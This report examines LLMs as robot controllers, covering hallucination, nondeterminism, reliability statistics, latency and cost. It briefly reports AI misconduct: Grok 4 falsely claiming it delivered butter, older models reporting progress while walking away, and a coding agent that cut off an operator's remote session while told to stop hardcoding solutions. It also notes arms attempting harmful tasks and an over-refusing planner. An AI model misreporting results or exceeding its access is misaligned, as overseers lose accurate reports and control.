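Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people rating answers for training often prefer confident ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

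Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, its expected score for giving it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is 0.5. Answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every LLM will hallucinate on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by answering what it can look up or compute and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true if the program may decline to answer. A robot controller can also decline, by stopping and asking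 someone.

### Training on outcomes, and the rates in 2026

Vedder thinks that reinforcement learning has mostly solved the problem. He says early chat models treated their own wrong answers as evidence in later replies because they had learned to rely on whatever the conversation already contained. When training rewards only the final result of a long chain of reasoning, an uncorrected false step usually leads to a wrong result, so training favours chains that check and withdraw earlier claims. OpenAI likewise writes that its reasoning models learn to recognise their mistakes.

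This works best where careful reasoning can reach the answer, as in mathematics. If the model lacks a fact, ordinary right-or-wrong rewards still favour guessing, because admitting ignorance earns zero, the same as a wrong guess.

The measured rates fit this distinction. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score was 33 in Artificial Analysis's spring 2026 ranking, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 44 in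 September. Later in the autumn, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54.

Most of that improvement came from knowing more and making fewer wrong guesses overall. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly in the spring and scored 20, so it must have answered about 37% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly in the autumn and scored 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. But when Fable 5.1 didn't give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time. Marcus had predicted that models of late 2026 would invent facts about as readily as those of early 2025. He was too pessimistic about the total number of falsehoods, but closer to right about how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

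A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself to make a language model a suitable controller, since a robot that refused every job would also make very few mistakes. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything it didn't know.

Caution about facts also does not guarantee caution about movements. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "unsure" to 55.2% of questions on a multilingual factual test and got only 12.1% wrong. But when the same model supervised MolmoAct in the simulated kitchen, it replaced sound movements with its own more often than it should have.

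### Objects that are not there

A robot's hallucinations concern its surroundings. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic study of these hallucinations in robot planners driven by LLMs. They gave twelve models an instruction and a written list of the objects in a simulated home, and asked for a set of goals, such as "book on shelf". They then changed the instruction or the list so that the two no longer matched. The table gives the share of absent objects (original names in the third row) that still appeared in the models' goals in VirtualHome, one of two simulated environments.

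| Change | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction mentions an extra object that isn't there | 0.2% | 3% | 0% |
| An object the task needs is missing | 46% | 31% | 8% |
| The list uses a synonym, such as "pail" for "bucket" | 37% | 27% | 7% |
| Everything the task needs is missing | 40% | 61% | 20% |

The models handled a stray mention of a printer or a refrigerator well, but they rarely rejected an impossible task. When told to put a book on a shelf in a room that had neither, most models still produced the goal. The error in the third row is less worrying, since a model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has interpreted the scene correctly, though the software that acts on its output might fail to find a bucket.

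A plan could be wrong even when it included no invented objects. When the room had no washing machine, one plan was to turn on the shower instead. Another included a note that there was no cat to pick up and stroke, then set the goal of picking up some clothes. Counting invented objects therefore understates how often a planner would send a robot to do the wrong thing.

No robot moved in this study, and its models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models seem better at rejecting false premises, but the digest of Anthropic's system card reports a rate of only 80% for Mythos Preview on a test of this, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. A request to load a dishwasher that doesn't exist contains the same kind of false premise.

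A real object that appears to be in the wrong place can mislead a robot as badly as a hallucinated one. Berman and colleagues placed a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with its back to an overturned table about 25 feet away, marked with a large blue X. The model had to find the table and walk the robot to within a metre of it. In the run with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the robot happened to be facing a glass door that reflected the table. Grok sent it charging at the door, and the researchers stopped it before it hit the glass.

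### Wrong beliefs about position and success

In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 controlled the same robot with a green crosshair drawn at the centre of the camera image. The model noted a small bin to the left of the crosshair and confidently concluded that the way was clear. But the bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

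Opus 4.6 identified the object correctly but misjudged the robot's path. The crosshair marks only the centre of that path, and the robot's width also matters. A robot 30 cm wide walking straight ahead will hit a bin 20 cm wide if the bin's centre is within 25 cm of the line it is following. At a distance of one metre, with the 600-pixel focal length used earlier, 25 cm is 150 pixels, so a bin could appear 100 pixels to the left of the crosshair and still be in the way. Like DeepSeek-V3 with the letters, the model had the relevant information but failed to use it, so training it to say "I don't know" might not have helped.

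The third kind of hallucination is a false report of success or progress. In Butter-Bench, for example, Grok 4 falsely reported that it had delivered the butter. In the search for the table, the most common failure was stopping more than a metre away. Older models sometimes reported that the robot was getting closer while it was walking away.

The three kinds can produce the same visible failure, so it helps to test them separately. *AGENTSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for simulated household robots, does part of this by scoring whether the model identifies the objects correctly, whether its plan is sound and whether the robot completes the task.

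### Whether new evidence corrects the mistake

The case against using an LLM as a controller is that a single hallucination can cause irreversible harm. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a robot told to put knives into a dishwasher that isn't there. It might put them in an empty cabinet, where someone could later get cut reaching in. A chatbot that described the same imaginary dishwasher would only confuse its user.

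The usual reply is that a robot, unlike a chatbot answering from memory, gets new evidence after every movement. Berman and colleagues saw this feedback help when a robot walked down a hallway at a slight angle. Opus 4.6 detected that the hallway was drifting left of the crosshair, inferred that the robot was facing too far right, and corrected its course.

Another of their experiments suggests that early mistakes need not affect the rest of an attempt. In the simulated kitchen, they deleted most of the record of each attempt, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. If the models had relied on the whole record, their success rates should have dropped sharply. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. Because the models relied mostly on recent steps, a false belief from early in an attempt had less chance to influence later steps. Relying on recent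 steps is a drawback on long tasks, where the robot has to remember where it has been.

Looking again can't prevent harm that happens before the next image arrives. An arm can pick up a misplaced block, but it can't undo spilling bleach or breaking a glass. Looking again also fails if every new image supports the same mistake. As a robot walks towards a glass door, a table reflected in it gets larger, as a real table would. If a model misread each image independently 10% of the time, it would misread three in a row only once in a thousand attempts. But a reflection can mislead it in all three, so looking again adds almost nothing. And if the model wrongly reports that it has succeeded, it stops looking.

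A model can also see the scene correctly and miss the danger. In September 2026, Robocurve's RoboHarm test asked models to perform tasks such as pushing a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that, excluding a task to stab a baby doll, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted what was asked in 158 of 160 trials. Fable 5.1 refused to stab the doll all 20 times, but that was the only task whose instruction named a violent act, so the refusals don't show that the model recognised the danger from the scene.

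Hallucination doesn't rule out using an LLM for jobs such as sorting blocks, where the robot can see a mistake and undo it, but it does rule out leaving a current model in sole charge where the first mistake could injure someone.

### Giving the model a measurement

Extra reasoning fixed the letter counting but barely helped on most of Berman and colleagues' robot tests. Chakraborty and colleagues found that when everything a task needed was missing, Gemini 2.5 Flash named absent objects more often with reasoning on (62%) than off (47%). Longer reasoning can't correct a distance the model has misread from the image.

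Giving the models the distance directly helped much more. The cursor did this, and it raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. Every other model also improved greatly. With 50 attempts per condition, Mythos Preview went from 3 successes to 16, a difference too large to be luck. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects contained much the same information but made little difference, perhaps because the models still had to read it off a picture.

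The same was true of walking. A text compass giving the robot's heading in degrees improved the score in every configuration. The crosshair, which only marks the centre of the image, had almost no effect on average and may have contributed to the collision with the bin. Replacing the robot's forward view with one from behind and above it raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

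The cursor's readings presumably came from the simulator, which has the exact position of every object. A real robot would need a depth sensor and a program to recognise objects, and both make mistakes. Even with perfect readings, Mythos Preview failed two thirds of the time.

Telling the model what it got wrong can also help. On the impossible tasks, when Chakraborty and colleagues told Llama-3-8B which objects in its goals didn't exist and asked it to try again, the share of absent objects it named fell from 66% to 25%. General advice to check its work lowered the share only to 59%. But the specific correction requires knowing which objects are missing, and a program with that information could simply reject the plan.

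Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule suggests when an uncertain robot should act. If spilling a pan of hot water is nine times as bad as delivering it is good, the robot should carry the pan only when it is more than 90% sure of succeeding, and otherwise look again or ask for help. The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models judge their own answers reasonably well, but that evidence comes from multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and may not be a good guide to whether a model can judge its own grip on a pan.

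Berman and colleagues also call for ways to let a model affect some objects while blocking it from others. Such limits work even when the model is wrong. A separate program that stopped the legs whenever a sensor detected something close ahead would have kept the robot from reaching the bin, whatever Opus 4.6 had concluded about the crosshair. The glass door is a harder case because the laser scanners on many robots can miss clear glass.

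## Whether variable output can be made reliable enough

An LLM-controlled robot may do two different things when given the same instruction twice. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of people who directed a robot through an LLM, six participants reported that similar prompts produced different plans. Sometimes a new plan reordered the movements, leaving the robot's joints in an awkward position from which it couldn't reach its goal. One participant couldn't understand why the same prompts had worked in the first trial and failed in the next two.

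Engineers can remove much of the variation in a language model's output, but that alone won't make a robot reliable, because the robot may make the same mistake every time.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

Software picks each token partly at random, using probabilities that it computes from the network's scores z:

p(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The temperature T sets how random the choice of token is. If the only candidates were "left" with a score of 2 and "right" with a score of 1, the software would pick "left" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

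In practice, language models' answers still vary at a temperature of zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of GPT-4o mini's repeated runs at that setting gave distinct outputs, compared with 9% for a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums, so the output depends slightly on how many other people are using the server.

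Researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. When the researchers rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42.

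Their fix works only on one type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method for getting identical results on different types. The variation can affect accuracy as well as wording. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the number and type of chips and the batch size, because a tiny difference early in a chain of reasoning can change the steps that follow.

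Companies that sell access to a model can change it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent updates among the reasons commercial models give different answers to the same input. A robot's owner can't prevent such an update, and may not learn of it until the robot starts behaving differently.

### Variable and unreliable are different things

A model can phrase its reasoning differently each time and still send the robot the same command. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) therefore distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation in the process the model controls. Even different movements may be harmless. For example, the trained policy π0.7 may steer a robot past a cup on either side.

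Identical outputs for identical inputs would also help a robot less than a programmer, because a robot almost never gets the same input twice. The light changes, or the cup stands two millimetres further left. Changes in input seem to matter more than rounding does. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), vision-language models scored how well a robot was doing. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when an identical request was repeated ten times, and 0.52 when the instruction was reworded but the images stayed the same.

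A fixed program can be extremely unreliable. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to write control programs for seven simulated tasks and then froze the best program. In 100 trials of each task, it wiped up a spill 100 times and fitted a nut onto a peg once. Some variation is useful, because a robot that repeats a failed grasp from the same position in the same way will probably fail again. The frozen program retries with a new plan when its own checks detect a failure.

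### How small error rates add up

If a task fails when any of its steps fails, and each of its n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

Retrying helps a great deal. If the robot notices a share d of its failures and retries each of them once, the chance of getting through a step becomes

p + (1 − p) × d × p

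If each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the system detects 90% of failures and retries those steps once, the success rate per step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 99.3%, and the whole task succeeds 86% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps, no retries | 20 steps, 90% of failures noticed and retried once |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 86% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

The robot never noticed most of the remaining failures in the 95% case. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate from 86% to only 90%, while noticing 99% of failures, still with a single retry, would raise it to 94%. Failures that the robot mistakes for successes are therefore a bigger problem than frequent failures that it notices. Retrying also works only if the failure did no lasting damage.

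Failures are often not independent. If a bottle is too slippery for the gripper, the second grasp fails for the same reason as the first. If half of all failures had a cause like this, which no retry could overcome, the 86% success rate would fall to 56%. Dependence can also raise the success rate. If glare ruined every step in 5% of attempts at the task and nothing went wrong in the others, each step would still succeed 95% of the time, but the whole task would also succeed 95% of the time, instead of 36%.

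Tests of planning alone show the same decline as tasks get longer. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) compared planners on navigation instructions. One LLM-based planner got every single-step instruction right but only 65.6% of the multi-step ones, and the best planner on these got 80.3% right.

### What a few successful trials prove

GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, which is often quoted as a 95% success rate. The uncertainty is usually expressed as the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the result. The exact version of this range, the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 75% to 99.9%. At a true rate of 75%, 19 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at 99.9%, 19 or fewer would happen equally rarely. The Wilson interval, a common approximation, is slightly narrower.

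| Result | True rates that fit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 63 of 70 | 80.5% to 95.9% |
| 90% of 1,030 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

The last two rows are examples from NVIDIA's article introducing its RoboLab benchmark. Few robot tests are nearly that large. Arkhangelskiy, who created the PhAIL leaderboard for bin-picking robots, says that tests of VLAs on real robots usually have at most 25 attempts per condition and almost never report an interval.

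Comparing two robots takes even more attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that it takes about 356 per robot to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

Small trials can still reveal large differences. After Robocurve improved the control software for Astra, the robot stood three bottles upright in 10 out of 10 attempts, up from 5 out of 10, Laurente-Ticong reports. According to the Wilson intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), these results are consistent with true success rates of 24% to 76% before the change and 72% to 100% after it, ranges that barely overlap. If the new software had made no difference, all five failures would have occurred with the old software in only about one in 60 such experiments. The new software therefore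 very probably helped, but ten successes in a row don't prove that Astra can do the task reliably.

Proving high reliability takes far more. If a robot has completed N attempts without any failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where 45 flawless runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5%. Showing 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 flawless attempts, because a robot with a true rate of exactly 99.9% would complete 3,000 in a row only 5% of the time. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. At Pantograph's pace of 160 attempts in a day and a half, 3,000 would take four weeks. If the model's developer updated it in the third week, the results would come from two different models.

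These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent, but *Physical AI* points out that they may share a setup or an operator. If somebody has knocked the camera slightly out of place, every attempt that day has the same error, so 20 attempts may provide little more evidence than a few.

The robot's hardware can also fail. Tom's Hardware reports that 25 of the 300 trials in Robocurve's RoboHarm test ended because an arm overheated, so even a perfect model could have completed only about 92% of them.

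### What factories, warehouses and homes need

Most industrial robots avoid the problem of variable output. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of those in use follow scripted routines or have a person steering them. A scripted arm can repeat one movement all year because the factory delivers each part to the same place. Companies turn to learned or LLM-based control for jobs where they can't keep conditions that consistent.

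Buyers judge such a robot by how it performs over a working day. Nebius, a cloud company that helped found PhAIL, says warehouse operators want throughput and reliability figures for real commercial tasks, so PhAIL's leaderboard measures units per hour and the time between failures or requests for human help. Slides from the project, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), give April results for four openly available VLAs. The best worked at 5% of human speed, and a person had to step in about every four minutes, or roughly 120 times in an eight-hour shift.

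A warehouse robot that picked up one item every ten seconds would attempt 2,880 picks in an eight-hour shift. At 96%, the success rate of Google's humanoid pilot at Mercedes-Benz, somebody would have to deal with 115 failures a shift, or about one every four minutes. At 99% there would be 29, and at 99.9% about three. To need help only once a shift, the robot would have to succeed 99.97% of the time. A robot this busy would at least provide evidence of its reliability quickly, since one shift would include nearly the 3,000 attempts that would take Pantograph four weeks.

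A robot on a production line must also keep pace with the line. The Robot Report describes a Sanctuary AI system that inserts a flexible wire into a moving target on a conveyor at the speed of the customer's line. The company measured the system's reliability, cycle time and safety against production benchmarks, which is a much harder test than measuring its success rate in a laboratory.

A home robot might do only 20 jobs a day. With a 99% success rate it would fail about every five days, and with 99.9%, about every seven weeks. Whether a household would accept that depends on whether a failure means dropping a sock or spilling a pan of hot water. A company could collect 3,000 attempts in a day by putting 150 robots in 150 homes, but the average could hide a home where the robot fails constantly because of, for example, a glass table.

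### Freezing the program

Elmaaroufi and colleagues do the variable part of the work before deployment. Their method, Robotics Harness Optimization (RHO), starts from a simple multi-file control program. A coding agent reads the program's results, edits the files, runs the new version in a simulator and examines the failures. The system accepts the new version only if it earns more reward than its parent on a small sample of attempts. It also keeps any version that does best on at least one validation attempt, even if its average is poor, because most lines of development reached a dead end and the eventual winner came from one of the few that didn't. After 200 rounds, the researchers froze the version with the best average.

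The frozen program succeeded in 490 of 700 simulated trials, or 70%, although the agent had practised on only a tenth of them. No LLM wrote or corrected code during the trials. CaP-Agent0, the system from the CaP-X study, scored 68.3% with up to 66 model calls per trial, and 24% when it had to write its program in one attempt without feedback. Having an agent correct the program beforehand therefore seems to give most of the benefit of correcting it during the trials.

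The overall lead of 12 successes in 700 could easily be luck, and the results for single tasks differ much more:

| Task (100 trials each) | Frozen program | CaP-Agent0 with live corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restack cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Fit a nut | 1 | 0 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Hand over between arms | 86 | 20 |

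Freezing the program has practical advantages that the average doesn't reflect. The owner can read the code, test it 3,000 times and know that it won't change afterward. The owner can also use it for wiping and lifting and leave the nut to another machine. Anything the agent does while writing the program also happens away from the robot. This matters because in one early run, an agent told to stop hardcoding solutions cut off the operator's remote session and overloaded the computer.

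The researchers also tested RHO on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the positions of objects or the wording of tasks. The program they had developed on the original kitchen tasks succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the VLA π0.5, which scores over 90% on the original tasks. But when the researchers swapped the objects in one set of tasks, RHO succeeded only 12.2% of the time, less often than CaP-Agent0. All of these trials were in simulation, and the researchers expect to have to retune the programs for real robots.

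### Leaving the motion to a trained policy

A trained policy that runs on the robot is also a fixed version that its owner can test, and it corrects its movements many times faster than an LLM can. But it still samples its motions and sometimes fails, so the LLM has to detect the failures. In *CarryOn* (2026), a vision-language model compares new camera images with earlier ones while a VLA moves the arm, then decides whether to wait, go on to the next step or start a recovery. This raises d in the retry formula if the vision-language model reads the images correctly, but Gemini Robotics ER 2's weak results at judging progress suggest that it often may not.

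Developers can also build the LLM's corrections into the system in advance, as in RHO. *RoboArchitect* (2026) begins with a program that passes on a trained policy's movements unchanged. A coding model studies recordings of the failures and rewrites the program. The new version may follow the policy, use other tools or command the arm itself. *Scale and Selection* (2026) gave a coding agent a VLA that it could use or take over from, then trained the VLA further on the resulting recordings. Without an LLM, the new policy scored 62.2% on the RoboCasa365 benchmark, 4.8 points more than before. The gain is modest, and the score is still far below what a warehouse would need.

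### Checks and safety controllers

Software can also reject a bad plan before the robot moves. *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026) required two models to write their plans in a strict format, and each produced a valid, successful plan in 20 out of 20 tries for the same object. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) found that adding symbolic rules to LLM planners made their plans more repeatable in simpler environments. A format or a rule can guarantee that a plan is well formed, but not that objects are where the model thinks they are.

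Stricter checks reduce the number of tasks a robot completes. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* proposes a planner that asks for clarification or refuses when an instruction looks doubtful. The planner got 42.6% of the multi-step instructions right, about half the best planner's score. The added caution may be worthwhile for a robot carrying chemicals but not for one sorting socks.

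Conventional safety controllers limit a robot's speed, force and reach, and the LLM can't override them. They are valuable because engineers can analyse a small program that stops the arm whenever it presses too hard, whereas showing through trials that a robot injures someone less than once in a million movements would take about three million movements without an injury. Such a program doesn't help the robot finish its task, though.

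## Whether a large model can be fast and cheap enough

A safety controller can stop an arm within milliseconds, but an LLM takes seconds to decide what the arm should do next. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, current models make 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. unwire.hk reports that GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per reply on average when it controlled the robot directly in NVIDIA's simulated RoboLab-120 test, while the specialised models took milliseconds.

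### How far an arm moves during one reply

NVIDIA's leaderboard for that test lists speeds of about 2 to 7 cm a second for a range of trained policies. The table shows how far an arm would travel between decisions at 5 cm a second and at 50 cm a second, which is closer to a person's pace.

| Controller | Time per decision | Distance at 5 cm/s | Distance at 50 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast enough to balance a legged robot | 12 milliseconds | 0.6 mm | 6 mm |
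| π0, a small VLA | 73 milliseconds | 3.7 mm | 3.7 cm |
| Current LLM without extended reasoning | 2.5 to 5 seconds | 12.5 to 25 cm | 1.25 to 2.5 m |
| GPT-6 Astra in NVIDIA's test | 18.56 seconds | 93 cm | 9.3 m |

A Franka arm can reach about 85 cm, so even at 5 cm a second it would run out of reach before Astra's next command arrived. The gripper in the earlier block example had 1.5 cm to spare on each side, so it could move at only 0.6 cm a second to stay within that margin during a 2.5-second wait.

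The practical answer is for the arm to make a short move, stop, and wait for the model's next reply. This is safe but slow. If each move took one second and each reply took 18.56 seconds, the arm would be moving about 5% of the time. Laurente-Ticong notes that the robot in Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test also spent only a small fraction of each session moving.

A fixed arm can work this way because a block on a table stays where it is. Berman and colleagues think LLM-controlled arms are already plausible in laboratories and light manufacturing. The method fails when objects are moving. A part on a conveyor running at 10 cm a second travels 25 to 50 cm while the model is replying, and a cup knocked off an 80 cm high table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds.

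### Why a humanoid can't wait

A standing humanoid is always starting to fall, much like a broom balanced on a fingertip. If its centre of mass is a small distance x₀ in front of its ankles and nothing corrects the error, the distance grows as

x(t) = x₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height of the centre of mass, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. For a small humanoid with its centre of mass 70 cm up, an error of 1 cm becomes 3.3 cm after half a second and 10 cm after 0.8 seconds. By then the centre of mass is roughly over the toes, and the robot has to take a step or fall.

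In about 0.8 seconds, a controller making 83 decisions a second would make about 66, while an LLM that replies every 2.5 seconds would make no corrections. Pausing the simulator, as Berman and colleagues did, hides this problem. Letting a small, fast controller handle balance solves it, as Artificial Analysis did in its humanoid test.

### Why smaller models are faster

The largest version of RT-2 has 55 billion parameters and produced one to three commands a second, so each command took between a third of a second and a second. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, about 17 times fewer, and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a whole second of motion. One run of π0 takes 5 to 14 times less time than one run of RT-2, and because it produces up to 50 movements instead of one, the time per movement is 230 to 680 times shorter. Producing many movements per run accounts for more of the gain than the smaller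 size does, although the two models ran on different hardware.

Size matters because a chip has to read the parameters from memory to produce each token. Suppose a computer on a robot reads 200 gigabytes a second and each parameter takes one byte. It could read a model of π0's size in 17 milliseconds. A model with 2 trillion parameters would take 10 seconds per token, if it fitted in memory. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but even if this model used only a twentieth of them, a 40-token command would take 20 seconds, not counting any reasoning beforehand. Data centres avoid this by spreading a model over many chips with much faster memory.

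A larger model isn't always much better. In a June 2026 copy of NVIDIA's leaderboard, the world-action model DreamZero, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 25.7% of 1,200 simulated attempts and is listed with two 80-gigabyte chips. Cosmos3-Edge-Policy, another world-action model, with 4 billion parameters and 9.2 gigabytes of memory, succeeded in 22.9% and moved nearly twice as fast. π0, an older model of similar size, succeeded in 5%.

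### Robocurve's comparison of two harnesses

A developer who can't make the model reply faster can still make it reply less often. In November 2026, the startup Robocurve tested GPT-6.2 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to a robot. Changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 66% to 97%. The better harness let the model write its own tools and send several moves per turn.

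Sending several moves at once suits a job such as capping a pen. The model can order a quick move to line up the cap and two slow ones to push it on, then wait for one reply instead of three.

Laurente-Ticong reports that new tools Robocurve developed with OpenAI's Codex let Astra change the speed of a movement and send several commands without waiting for a reply each time. In Robocurve's bottle test, these tools cut the median time to stand three bottles upright from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average model cost per attempt from $164.34 to $12.72. Half the attempts with the original controls failed, so each success had cost about $329.

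The cost fell thirteenfold while the time fell only fourfold. A likely reason is that an LLM usually receives the whole record of the session again with every call. If each of n calls adds k tokens to the record, the model reads

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 2,000 new tokens per call, 175 calls add up to about 31 million tokens, and 88 calls to about 8 million. Halving the number of calls cuts the reading by about three quarters, so making 3.6 times fewer calls would be enough to explain a thirteenfold saving.

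The same effect probably explains the high cost of NVIDIA's best result with GPT-6 Astra. Under direct control, a successful task cost about $1.96. In a continuous Codex session, a successful task used 30.9 million tokens and cost about $36.40, nearly 19 times as much. The success rate was 8.5 points higher in the continuous session.

The 30.9 million input tokens would have cost about $309 at full price, so nearly all of them must have been cached. OpenAI charges much less for cached tokens, which its servers have already processed. It has since cut the price of cached input by 60%, to $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the new prices, the same session would cost about $17.

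### Feedback saves time too

Sending fewer images and readings to the model can make a task take longer, because a model without feedback on its errors needs more attempts to correct them. In autumn 2026, researchers connected four general-purpose models to the RoboColiseum simulator through one harness and then removed parts of it. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, when the harness no longer reported how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3.

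Removing depth information also lowered success to 80%, but the runs became shorter on average. Without a history of earlier steps, the system succeeded in only two of four block-in-box layouts, down from all four. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same attempt to place it. A shorter history makes each call cheaper, but repeated attempts can add enough calls to outweigh the savings.

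Even the complete harness averaged about two minutes per planning decision. Giving the model simpler choices doesn't necessarily help. Toropov let Astra pick from ready-made movements described in words, and it succeeded in only 25% of attempts on the easier of two tests. When Astra chose its own movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on the harder test, but it needed adjustments for its slowness and cost about $5 per attempt.

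### The price of a specialised model

Robocurve also tested Dream-1, a specialised robot model. It cost $0.15 and took 1.4 minutes per trial, compared with $9.46 and 6 minutes for the general-purpose model, making it about 63 times cheaper and four times faster. Over an eight-hour shift of continuous trials, Dream-1 would make about 340 attempts for $51, and the general-purpose model 80 attempts for $757. The general-purpose model alone would cost about $95 an hour, far more than most warehouses pay a person.

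These prices leave out the cost of making the specialised model, including collecting recordings and training it for each new job, so a general-purpose model can be cheaper for a job that a robot will do only a few times. If preparing Dream-1 for a task cost $5,000 (an invented figure), the model would pay for itself after about 540 attempts. A busy warehouse would pass that number in two days, but a laboratory might never repeat an experiment that often.

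General-purpose models are also getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimates that, for LLMs in general, the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, a 63-fold gap would close in about two to two and a half years, provided that Dream-1 got no cheaper. Hard tasks may stay expensive, though. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, projects that at the pace seen since September, the top system will succeed at about 90% of the most difficult tasks in a prominent test on real robots by late 2027. Each task would take minutes and cost around $12.

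### Calling the large model rarely or not at all

A large model's slowness matters less if it makes only a few decisions and a faster model makes the rest. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes such a system for RoboMME, a benchmark of tasks that need memory, such as finding an object that has been hidden. GPT-6 Astra chooses the next subgoal, the vision-language-action model π0.5 carries it out, and a small vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters checks after each group of movements whether the subgoal is complete. The system calls Astra again only when the small model detects that the subgoal is complete or when something relevant happens in the task.

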